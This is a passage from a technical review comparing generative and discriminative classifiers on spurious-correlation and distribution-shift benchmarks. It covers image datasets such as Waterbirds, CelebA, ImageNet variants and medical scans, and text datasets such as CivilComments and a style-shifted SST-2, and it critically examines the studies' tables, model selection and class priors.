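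Kasa and colleagues attribute the effect of noise to the fact that a generative model has to model every feature. Small errors in modeling these features can add up, as they can with irrelevant detail in images. Suppose MADE's predicted means for each noise feature differ between the classes by 0.3 standard deviations when they should be equal. Each feature then adds a random error of about 0.3 nats to the comparison. The total error is typically about 0.4 nats with two noise features and 0.3 × √64 = 2.4 nats with 64, which is more than the spurious feature's correct contribution. MADE's extra capacity did not prevent the decline, since it had 42,372 parameters with 64 noise features and the MLP had 25,346.

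This result differs from Li and colleagues' finding that noise harms the discriminative classifier more, but the two studies mostly cover different conditions. Kasa and colleagues used between 2 and 64 noise features, compared with about 1,000 in the LDA simulations. With a variance of 0.36, the squares of 64 noise values add up to only about 23, so memorizing an example through noise requires a squared weight norm 16 times as large as with 1,024 features. Once there are many more examples than features, a linear classifier can no longer adjust each example's margin separately. An MLP is more flexible, but its success suggests that it did not need to memorize much. In the phase diagrams, the discriminative classifier also does better when the noise is small. Neither study uses data with a thousand noise features to test a generative network that can represent both peaks.

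## Evidence from images

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on four image benchmarks, covering photographs, tissue slides and satellite images. Their generative classifier was the most accurate under every shift, but its lead over the best discriminative method ranged from 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds to 0.5 on CelebA.

### CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the size of each group in CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair:

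| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

Gender is a weaker clue here than the background is in Waterbirds. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the more probable answer. Gender matters when the hair color is unclear, such as in dim light. There are 48 men with other hair colors for every blond man, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution would call a man blond only if the hair in the picture were at least 48 times as probable for a blond person as for anyone else. If the blond and non-blond classes had equal weight, a factor of about 8.4 would be enough.

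The tissue images in Camelyon17 show lymph nodes, with three hospitals in the training set and another one in the test set.

A model can lose accuracy on the satellite images in FMoW because places change over time or because a region looks unlike most of the training images.

### How the comparison worked

Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and selected them by class-balanced in-distribution accuracy, without group labels, because people rarely know beforehand how the data will change.

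The discriminative ResNets were tuned over 48 combinations of size, learning rate and weight decay, while the generative diffusion model used only the default settings. However, the diffusion model was larger and used a pretrained image encoder.

The discriminative models also trained on enlarged random crops of the images, a common way to add variety. On Waterbirds, a crop can leave out most of the bird but keep the label, which trains the network to recognize the background. This could explain some of the discriminative models' poor worst-group accuracy, and training without the crops would be an easy way to check.

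### Accuracy under each shift

Each cell in the table gives ID accuracy, then accuracy under the shift, in percent. The third column shows whichever of LfF, JTT and class reweighting (RWY) did best under the shift:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Best other baseline | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.8 / 32.2 | 88.1 / 32.9 (JTT) | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 (RWY) | 91.2 / 69.4 |
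| Camelyon17, new hospital | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 (RWY) | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW, worst region in later years | 51.1 / 27.5 | 52.1 / 31.8 (JTT) | 62.8 / 35.8 |

The difference is clearest on Waterbirds. Even without the pretrained encoder, the generative classifier led by about 29 points on the worst group. But the discriminative models were weak on this dataset overall. Their ID accuracy was below 91%, while a classifier that used only the background, and always identified it correctly, would score 95%. The discriminative models had apparently not learned to recognize even the background reliably, which is plausible with only 4,795 training images.

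On CelebA, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 69.4% and RWY's was 68.9%, a difference that may be a single image. The worst group is probably blond men, with 180 test images, in which case the two classifiers got 125 and 124 right. RWY's ID accuracy was 2.9 points higher.

The CelebA result is weak evidence that generative training reduces reliance on the shortcut. The generative classifier beat ERM by 18.9 points on the worst group, but RWY achieved almost the same gain just by weighting the two classes equally, which a generative classifier also does when it leaves out the class prior. Equal weighting lowers the evidence needed to call a man blond from a factor of 48 to about 8.4, even if the classifier relies on gender as much as before.

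The generative classifier leads by 12.5 points on Camelyon17. However, Miller and colleagues found that models with similar in-distribution accuracy can differ widely on the new hospital, so a lead of this size from one generative training run could partly be luck, although the run without the pretrained encoder did even better.

On FMoW, the generative classifier was 10.7 points more accurate than JTT in-distribution and 4.0 points more accurate under the shift. Its accuracy fell more under the shift, by 27.0 points compared with 20.3 for JTT.

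### Better in general or more robust?

Li and colleagues plotted accuracy under the shift against in-distribution accuracy to separate robustness from general accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was on the discriminative models' trend line, but further up. On CelebA, and possibly on Camelyon17, it was above the line, which means it had effective robustness, or higher accuracy under the shift than its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

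The generative classifier thus shows effective robustness on CelebA, where it has almost no lead, but not on the dataset where its lead is largest. This is because it matched RWY's worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a lower ID accuracy. Such effective robustness is a sign that the models learn differently, but someone choosing a classifier for CelebA would gain nothing from it.

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the comparison requires extending the trend line well beyond the discriminative results. No discriminative method in the table exceeds 90.8% ID accuracy on Waterbirds or 52.1% on FMoW, while the generative classifier reached 96.8% and 62.8%. A trend can change outside the range where it was measured, so it is uncertain how a discriminative model with the same ID accuracy would do on the worst group.

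Each discriminative point in the plots is a separate training run, whereas the diffusion points are checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of a single run. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they aren't independent results, and the plots can't show how much a second run would have differed. Several complete runs per dataset would show whether the gap on CelebA and Camelyon17 is larger than the variation between runs.

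Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on two more datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30. Living-17 sorts ImageNet photographs into 17 classes of animals, and Entity-30 sorts them into 30 broader classes. In both, the training and test images of each class show different subclasses, so a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others. This is called a subpopulation shift in the original benchmark, but the test subclasses are absent from the training data, as in a domain shift.

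At the same ID accuracy, the generative classifier had higher OOD accuracy on both datasets, and the difference was much larger on Entity-30. The discriminative results came from the 2020 paper that introduced the benchmark. They covered several architectures, stronger data augmentation and adversarial training, but those models did not share a training setup with the diffusion model. The shift also changes many features at once, so it doesn't isolate reliance on a particular shortcut.

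### Pretrained networks and group labels

Li and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, which holds only for training from scratch without group labels. Luo and colleagues list much higher worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) gives higher ones still for CPT, a method from 2024 that uses group labels:

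| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier, from scratch | None | 79.4 | 69.4 |
| ERM, pretrained | None | 73.2 | 44.6 |
| SAGE, pretrained | None | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| JTT, pretrained | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR, pretrained | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO, pretrained | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| CPT | Yes | 93.5 | 92.0 |

On Waterbirds, pretraining seems to matter almost as much as the choice between generative and discriminative training. ERM scored 32.2% from scratch in one paper and 73.2% with pretraining in the other. This 41-point difference is close to the generative classifier's 46.5-point lead, although other settings also differed between the papers. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so a pretrained network has already learned to recognize birds in varied surroundings. On CelebA, however, pretrained ERM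 scored slightly lower than ERM from scratch.

Group labels in the validation set also make a large difference. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues list 81.1% for JTT when researchers use group labels to choose its settings and 40.6% when they don't. For LfF, the figures are 77.2% and 24.4%. Li and colleagues, who did not use group labels, got similarly low results, with 42.1% for JTT and 34.0% for LfF, both below ERM's 50.5%. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of working without group labels, not bad implementation of the baselines.

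Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses a generative model to make training images for an ordinary classifier, and it needs no group labels. It clusters similar training images and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate new images for each cluster, with more for rare clusters such as waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 then trains on the real and generated images, and a final step refits its last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

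Adding generated images is not enough to raise worst-group accuracy. When the prompt named only the class, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. Generating images for rare clusters raised it to 77.5%, and refitting the last layer contributed most of the remaining gain. The finished classifier needs only one pass per image, but the method relies on large outside datasets through ImageNet, CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

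For someone with a suitable pretrained network, these results favor a discriminative classifier on both datasets. The comparison of models trained from scratch is more relevant when no pretrained network fits the data, as may happen with unusual sensors or medical equipment. Neither comparison shows how well a generative classifier would do on Waterbirds if the whole diffusion model were pretrained on other images.

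### ImageNet shifts

Interest in the robustness of diffusion classifiers began with experiments on ImageNet. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues took a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and compared it with ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They tested the models on three shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places. ImageNet-A consists of photographs its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

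| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/32 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 29.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 37.8 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion classifier | 77.3 | 64.5 | 32.3 | 19.6 |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier was more than twice as accurate as the best discriminative model, even though its in-distribution (ID) accuracy was lower. On the other two datasets, it did about as well as one would expect from its ID accuracy. ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. A diffusion model is less likely to make the same mistakes, which could explain part of its lead.

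Also in 2023, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found that classifiers built from large pretrained generative models relied more on shape than on texture and made errors similar to those people make. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness could come from the extra training data or from something specific to diffusion. They train their models from scratch partly to rule out the extra data as the cause.

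To see whether the robustness extends to other generative models, Chen and colleagues compared several types on 100 ImageNet classes and five shifts. They added ImageNet-R, which contains artistic depictions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models:

| Model | ID | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
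|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.4 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| A-VARC⁺ | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
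| Rectified flow | 50.3 | 44.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.8 |

The diffusion classifier and ResNet-34 have almost the same ID accuracy, so their results are easy to compare. The diffusion classifier scores 11.1 points higher on ImageNet-A and 7.6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, but slightly lower on the other three datasets. A-VARC⁺, the visual autoregressive classifier, is closest to ResNet-18 in ID accuracy. It scores 6.4 points higher than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-A, but 9.8 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.1 points lower on ImageNet-R, and differs little on the others.

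Chen and colleagues used only ten images per class from each shifted dataset, or about 1,000 images per dataset. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The diffusion classifier's 1.7-point lead over ViT-B/16 on sketches could therefore be due to chance, but its leads over ResNet-34 on sketches and ImageNet-A are too large for that.

The ranking on ImageNet-A also changed from the 2023 study. ViT-B/16 trailed the diffusion model by 10.2 points in that study but led the same type of model by 5.5 in the later test. The later test covered fewer classes and images. It also tried only 25 noise samples per class before eliminating all but five classes, whereas Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested each class 250 times. The quick first stage may have eliminated the correct class more often on difficult photographs.

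### Is denoising the cause?

Chen and colleagues infer that the robustness to sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective, because A-VARC⁺ and the normalizing flow are also generative classifiers and neither does well on sketches.

Noise could plausibly have this effect because it hides fine texture before outlines and large shapes. To predict the noise at high noise levels, a diffusion model has to learn what the large shapes look like. The classifier then averages its errors over many noise levels, including those where little texture remains. A drawing has an outline but no natural texture, so such a model would have an advantage on drawings. However, the same advantage should then appear on paintings and cartoons, and the diffusion classifier had none on ImageNet-R.

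The rectified flow counts against the explanation more directly. Like a diffusion model, it learns from mixtures of images and noise, but it predicts the direction from one to the other. It scored only 3.9% on sketches, compared with 14.6% for the normalizing flow, although the two had nearly the same ID accuracy. Training on noisy images was therefore not enough to make it robust to sketches. Chen and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to larger prediction errors.

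The absence of noise is not the only difference between A-VARC⁺ and the diffusion model. Averaging over perturbed copies made the plain VAR classifier's likelihoods more stable and raised its accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 40.4%. Adding the fine-tuning with wrong labels then lowered it back to 36.0%. So part of A-VARC⁺'s weakness on sketches comes from its encoder and fine-tuning. The best version was still 13.3 points behind the diffusion classifier.

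Chang Ortega and colleagues trained joint energy-based models and showed that a generative objective without denoising can increase reliance on shape. They also changed images step by step to make them more probable under each model. The images moved toward textures in models with little weight on log p(x), while the preference for shape grew even stronger after a few steps in models with more weight.

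Shape bias would not explain all of the results under spurious correlations. It could help on Waterbirds, where the bird's outline distinguishes many waterbirds from landbirds. But in CelebA the core feature is hair color, and a preference for shape gives a model no obvious reason to rely on that instead of gender.

Robustness to noise might even be harmful on Waterbirds. Heavy noise hides the details of a small bird but leaves the overall color of an ocean or a forest visible, so a classifier that relied on high noise levels would have more evidence about the background than about the bird. The generative classifier's large lead on this dataset therefore needs a different explanation from the one for sketches.

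A replication with a different kind of generative model provides the best evidence so far on real-world shifts. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) tested RandAR, an autoregressive model that can predict an image's tokens in any order. On shifts from the WILDS benchmark, including FMoW, they compared it with diffusion transformers and three discriminative methods: ERM, RWY and ERM with σ-stitching, one of the margin-control losses.

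Sudakov and colleagues conclude that RandAR combined high in-distribution accuracy with strong robustness and did better overall than the diffusion model. On in-distribution FMoW images, both generative classifiers far outperformed the discriminative ones, as in the earlier experiments, and the diffusion model did slightly better than RandAR. These results suggest that a generative classifier does not need Gaussian noise to be robust, and that A-VARC⁺'s results do not hold for autoregressive image models in general.

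A broader version of the denoising explanation is still possible. An any-order model learns to predict hidden parts of an image from whichever parts are visible. This is close to masked diffusion, which hides random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise, and Sudakov and colleagues could score RandAR as either kind of model. The robust models may therefore have in common that they learn to restore damaged images.

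One could separate the two explanations by training a discriminative classifier on the same noisy images that a diffusion model sees and averaging its predictions over the noise levels. If this classifier were as robust as the diffusion model, the generative objective would not be necessary for robustness. If it still relied on the shortcut, noise alone would not explain the difference.

### Medical images

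Shortcuts are a particular concern in medicine because traces of the hospital or scanner can predict a diagnosis. Camelyon17 tests for this with tissue slides. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) applied diffusion classifiers to chest X-rays from CheXpert, to detect fluid around the lungs, and to photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, to detect melanoma. They balanced the classes in both datasets and split the images at random into training, validation and test sets, so they did not test the classifiers under a distribution shift.

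| Classifier | CheXpert | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Swin-B (a transformer) | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, from scratch | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Diffusion U-Net, from scratch | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

The diffusion classifiers that Favero and colleagues call competitive were about as accurate as the discriminative transformers on the X-rays, but at least 5.5 points behind ResNet-50. On the skin images, the diffusion models trained from scratch were less accurate than every discriminative model in the table, and only the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion came close to the best of them. Generative classifiers' higher ID accuracy on Camelyon17 is therefore not typical of all medical images.

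Their method changes how the classifier combines errors from different noise levels. Heavy noise produces large and variable errors, which can dominate an average. The method instead gives one vote per noise sample to the class with the lower error and predicts the class with the most votes. This improved accuracy on the X-rays, particularly with many samples. Classifying one image with 501 noise samples took 3.72 seconds on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

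The votes also indicate how certain the classifier is. When Favero and colleagues discarded the most uncertain 45% of predictions, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's accuracy on the rest rose to 95% for the X-rays and 100% for the skin images. But a confident classifier can still be using a shortcut. When data are split at random, a shortcut is as reliable in the test set as in the training set, so relying on it can make predictions both confident and correct.

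They suggest that generated images could help doctors find such shortcuts. The diffusion model can redraw a patient's X-ray as if the patient were healthy, and the differences show which regions the model associates with the disease. If it changed a hospital's marker on the film as well as the lungs, it may be relying on the marker. Measuring that reliance would require a shifted test set, like the one in Yang and colleagues' pneumonia experiment.

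## Evidence from text

The two main studies on text disagree. Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Kasa and colleagues found that the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on the same dataset at every model size. Part of the disagreement may come from the class prior, which matters a lot on a dataset where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

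### What CivilComments measures

Readers wrote these comments under online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority decided its label. According to *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave the discussion. The version in the WILDS benchmark has about 450,000 comments, including 269,038 for training and 133,782 for testing.

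Crowdworkers also marked which comments mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, and this mention is the spurious feature. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups, making 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports that roughly 8% of comments are toxic, but its table of comments by identity adds up to 11.4%. In that table, 15.0% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. The calculations below use 11.4%, which also fits the WILDS test set.

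The next table shows how often the test comments about each identity are toxic. The last two columns give the accuracy of a discriminative classifier that Koh and colleagues trained with group DRO, using the two classes as the groups so that the model could not neglect the rarer one:

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
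| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The classifier flagged harmless comments about an identity more often when a larger share of all comments about that identity were toxic. It missed the largest share of toxic comments about Christians, the identity with the lowest share of toxic comments. A shortcut based on identity would produce this pattern. But Koh and colleagues point out that comments about some identities may also be harder to judge, for instance because raters disagree about them more often.

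In CivilComments, the identity a comment mentions is a weaker clue to toxicity than the class frequencies. Before the classifier reads a comment, the log odds favor "non-toxic" by ln(0.886/0.114) = 2.05 nats. A mention of Black people shifts them toward "toxic" by only about 1.28 nats, so most comments that mention Black people are still non-toxic. *Change is Hard* accordingly lists CivilComments under class imbalance and attribute imbalance, not under spurious correlations.

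Low worst-group accuracy on this dataset can therefore mean that a classifier misses toxic comments of all kinds. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained text encoder, with plain ERM and got 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy. When they sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using information about identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Balancing the classes separately among comments that mention Black people and comments that don't did not improve worst-group accuracy further.

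### Two opposite rankings

Li and colleagues report these results for their text models, all trained from scratch:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| LfF | 87.9% | 49.4% |
| JTT | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Class reweighting (RWY) | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 8.1 points higher than ERM's and 3.3 points higher than RWY's, but its in-distribution accuracy was more than ten points lower than either's. Labeling every comment "non-toxic" would score about 88.6%, which is higher than the generative classifier's average accuracy.

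The classifier must have flagged many harmless comments. If it caught 70% of the toxic ones, an accuracy of 79.8% would mean it also flagged about 19% of the non-toxic ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would flag 80 toxic ones and 168 harmless ones, or about two harmless comments for every toxic one.

The discriminative baselines are also weak compared with pretrained models. The reweighted DistilBERT scored almost eight points higher on the worst group than the generative classifier, although it was selected using group labels. *Change is Hard* reports 68.6% without group labels, using a milder form of class reweighting on a smaller version of the dataset.

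Kasa and colleagues compared BERT, an encoder that reads the text in both directions, with GPT-2, which reads from left to right. They trained three sizes of each from scratch and also fine-tuned the standard pretrained versions, which have about 110 million and 137 million parameters. The generative GPT-2 starts each text with its class label, as in the class-token method. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent:

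| Classifier | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2 (generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2 (pseudo-generative) | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model (pseudo-generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

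The generative GPT-2 scored below BERT on both measures in every column. The smallest model scored zero on the hardest demographic group, which Kasa and colleagues describe as a complete failure on that group. Its average accuracy is exactly what a classifier would get by always answering "non-toxic". Such a classifier would score zero on toxic comments about every identity, so this result is not evidence of a demographic shortcut. The smallest masked model has the same two scores.

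All these results come from a single random seed. Koh and colleagues trained their ERM model five times because results on the smaller groups vary, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the BERT and GPT-2 runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

3.6 × √2 ≈ 5.1 points

The 5.5-point gap between BERT and generative GPT-2 at the largest size could easily be due to chance, as could Li and colleagues' 3.3-point lead over RWY. The gaps of 16.2 points at the medium size and 12.0 points with pretraining are too large to be due to chance.

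Kasa and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 differ in their attention, pretraining and number of parameters. They treat the text results as evidence about commonly used models and rely on their experiments with Gaussian data to support the claim that generative training is the cause. But the generative networks in those experiments could not represent the two peaks of the spurious feature.

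### Pseudo-generative classifiers

A pseudo-generative classifier learns to predict the text as well as the label, but it doesn't compare how probable the text is under each class. In the GPT-2 version, each training sequence is a comment followed by a separator and a token for the correct class. To classify a new comment, the model reads the text once and predicts which class token comes next.

The other version is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Training always hides the class token, so the model learns to predict it the same way. Both versions learn the class frequencies as part of p(y|x), so nobody has to decide whether to include a prior.

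At the two larger sizes trained from scratch, both the pseudo-generative and generative versions of GPT-2 had higher worst-group accuracy than BERT. At the largest size, the pseudo-generative version led BERT by 11.8 points and the generative version by 17.3. Kasa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on how a language model produces its classification.

Li and colleagues had tested the same label-last design in their comparison of training objectives, where it had the lowest worst-group accuracy, 35.4%. It came last in one study and first in the other, with a difference of almost 19 points.

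None of the obvious explanations fits. Li and colleagues' model had 42 million parameters, between the sizes that scored 52.9% and 54.0%. The average accuracies were nearly the same, at 91.7% and 92.1%, so there is no sign that one model flagged far more comments than the other. Li and colleagues also selected their models by class-balanced accuracy, which should have helped the worst group.

The two teams may have evaluated different groups. Kasa and colleagues list "Jewish" and "homosexual" among their identities, while the WILDS version has the broader "other religions" and "LGBTQ". Smaller groups give noisier results and can lower the minimum, but Kasa and colleagues had the higher score, so group size probably doesn't explain the gap. Regularization, training length or chance still could. The design was not reliably better even within one study, since the pretrained pseudo-generative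 GPT-2 scored below the pretrained BERT.

### What ignoring the prior does

The generative classifier's unusual combination of low average accuracy and high worst-group accuracy could come from the missing class prior.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and that a generative model can tell apart only three kinds of comment. The last column compares how common each kind is among toxic and non-toxic comments:

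| Kind of comment | Toxic | Non-toxic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive | 40 | 9 | 40 |
| Harsh | 40 | 144 | 2.5 |
| Mild | 20 | 747 | 0.24 |

Without the prior, the classifier answers "toxic" whenever the ratio is above 1, so it flags the abusive and the harsh comments. With the prior, the ratio has to be above 9, so it flags only the abusive ones:

| Decision rule | Toxic comments right | Non-toxic comments right | Average accuracy |
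|---|---|---|---|
| Prior left out | 80% | 83% | 82.7% |
| Prior included | 40% | 99% | 93.1% |

Leaving out the prior doubles accuracy on the rare class and lowers average accuracy by about ten points. The likelihoods are the same in both rows, so the model has not learned more about toxicity or come to rely less on any particular word.

The effect is large enough to account for the published numbers. If the likelihoods are accurate and the log-likelihood ratio is Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, a classifier that gets 79.8% of each class right without the prior would get 90.8% right on average with it. Its accuracy on toxic comments would fall to 35%. These figures are close to the 90.0% average accuracy and 36.7% worst-group accuracy that Kasa and colleagues report for their largest generative model. The match is only suggestive, because accuracy on all toxic comments is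 not the same as accuracy on the worst group.

It is also unclear whether Kasa and colleagues included the prior. They first define the rule as choosing the class with the highest p(x|y)p(y), but later describe the GPT-2 rule as assuming equal priors. However, the sum in their GPT-2 formula starts with the class token, so if their code follows the formula literally, it adds the model's learned probability of the class, which acts as a prior.

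A generative model can also favor the common class without a prior, because only about a ninth of its training comments carry the "toxic" token. As with a rare class of images, small modeling errors can add up to a disadvantage for "toxic". Either effect could make the smallest model answer "non-toxic" every time.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, RWY may have only partly removed the discriminative model's preference for the common class. It lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 4.8, whereas balanced sampling in Koh and colleagues' experiment changed them by 2.4 and 13.2 points. The encoder may have fitted nearly all its training comments, after which class weights have little effect. The RWY result therefore does not show how the discriminative model would perform if it flagged comments as readily as the generative one.

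The prior explanation is a hypothesis, and a comparison at matched thresholds would test it. Both kinds of classifier can use the rule

answer "toxic" if score(x) > t

The generative classifier's score is log p(x|toxic) − log p(x|non-toxic), and the discriminative classifier's is the log odds of "toxic". The researchers would choose the threshold t separately for each model on validation data, so that both flag the same share of comments, and then compare accuracy in each of the 16 groups. If the generative classifier's advantage disappeared, the prior would be enough to explain it. If the advantage remained, it would have to come from something other than flagging more comments. Neither team reports this comparison.

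Matching the thresholds matters because the threshold can change which group has the lowest accuracy. A high threshold misses toxic comments, while a low one flags harmless comments about identities that often appear in toxic ones. At the real class frequencies, 31.5% of comments that mention Black people are toxic. If the two classes were equally common, about 78% would be. A classifier that leaves out the prior can therefore label a comment toxic because of the identity it mentions, when the rest of the comment provides little evidence. A threshold between the two rules might raise both the average and the worst-group accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier.

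The same problem affects the claim of effective robustness on CivilComments. Lowering any classifier's threshold can reduce its average accuracy and raise its accuracy on toxic comments, which could move a discriminative model above the trend line too.

### Selection, pretraining and model size

The studies also chose their final models differently. Kasa and colleagues kept the versions with the highest weighted F1 on the validation set. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighting each by its size. This favors the common class, so a model that always answers "non-toxic" scores 0.833. The same model scores only 50% on class-balanced accuracy, the measure Li and colleagues used.

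*Change is Hard* found that, on CivilComments, selecting models by ordinary accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.7 points relative to the best possible selection, while selecting by class-balanced accuracy lowered it by 3.5. Weighted F1 was not compared, but it should behave more like ordinary accuracy. Selecting by weighted F1 could therefore explain why even BERT reached only 38% to 45% on the worst group, when other studies report 53% to 63% for encoders trained by ERM. It is a weaker explanation for the ranking, because all the models in the table were selected the same way.

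Pretraining cannot explain the disagreement, since the two studies' rankings are opposite even for models trained from scratch. Size alone cannot explain it either, although larger generative models did better in both studies. The generative model with 30.3 million parameters scored 27.1% in one study, and the one with 42 million scored 61.4% in the other.

The training settings may matter more. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and dropout of their generative model by its likelihood on the text. Kasa and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all their language models. This rate is common for fine-tuning a pretrained network but may be too low to train a generative model from scratch. If so, the smaller GPT-2 models might not have learned how toxic and non-toxic comments differ.

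### Movie reviews in two styles

The prior cannot explain the other text experiment, because its two classes are roughly balanced. Kasa and colleagues took SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite the sentences in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. One slang version begins "Ngl this movie's lowkey intense". In the training data, positive reviews were mostly in slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. The share of reviews that followed this pattern varied from 50% to 90%.

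At 90%, the generative GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero, and BERT's was about 27%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models followed style more often than sentiment in their worst group. Kasa and colleagues point out that a model that was just bad at Shakespearean English would do badly on both positive and negative reviews. GPT-2's near-zero score supports their reading, because a model that couldn't understand the reviews would still be right about half the time.

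The paper describes the test styles as random, which is inconsistent with the overall accuracy of about 90% it reports for both models. If the four combinations of style and sentiment were equally common, a model with no correct answers in one of them could score at most 75% overall. But on data that kept the 90/10 split, a rule that used only the style would score exactly 90% overall and 0% on the worst group. The overall figure therefore probably comes from data with the training correlation.

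The generative model also trailed BERT when style matched sentiment 50% of the time. Style provides no information about sentiment at that level, so this part of the gap must have a cause other than a shortcut, such as the generative model being a weaker classifier in general. But the gap grew steadily as the correlation became stronger, at all model sizes and including the pretrained models, and this growth is the evidence for a shortcut.

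Style may be an especially difficult shortcut for a generative classifier because it affects nearly every word, so the model could count the same evidence many times, as with the ten background pixels. At a 90% match, the style should be worth 2.2 nats in total. If the model wrongly treats each of 20 further words as another 0.3 nats of evidence, the total rises to 8.2 nats, which outweighs a phrase that favors the correct sentiment by 5 nats. An identity mention in CivilComments may take only one or two words, so the model has less to overcount.

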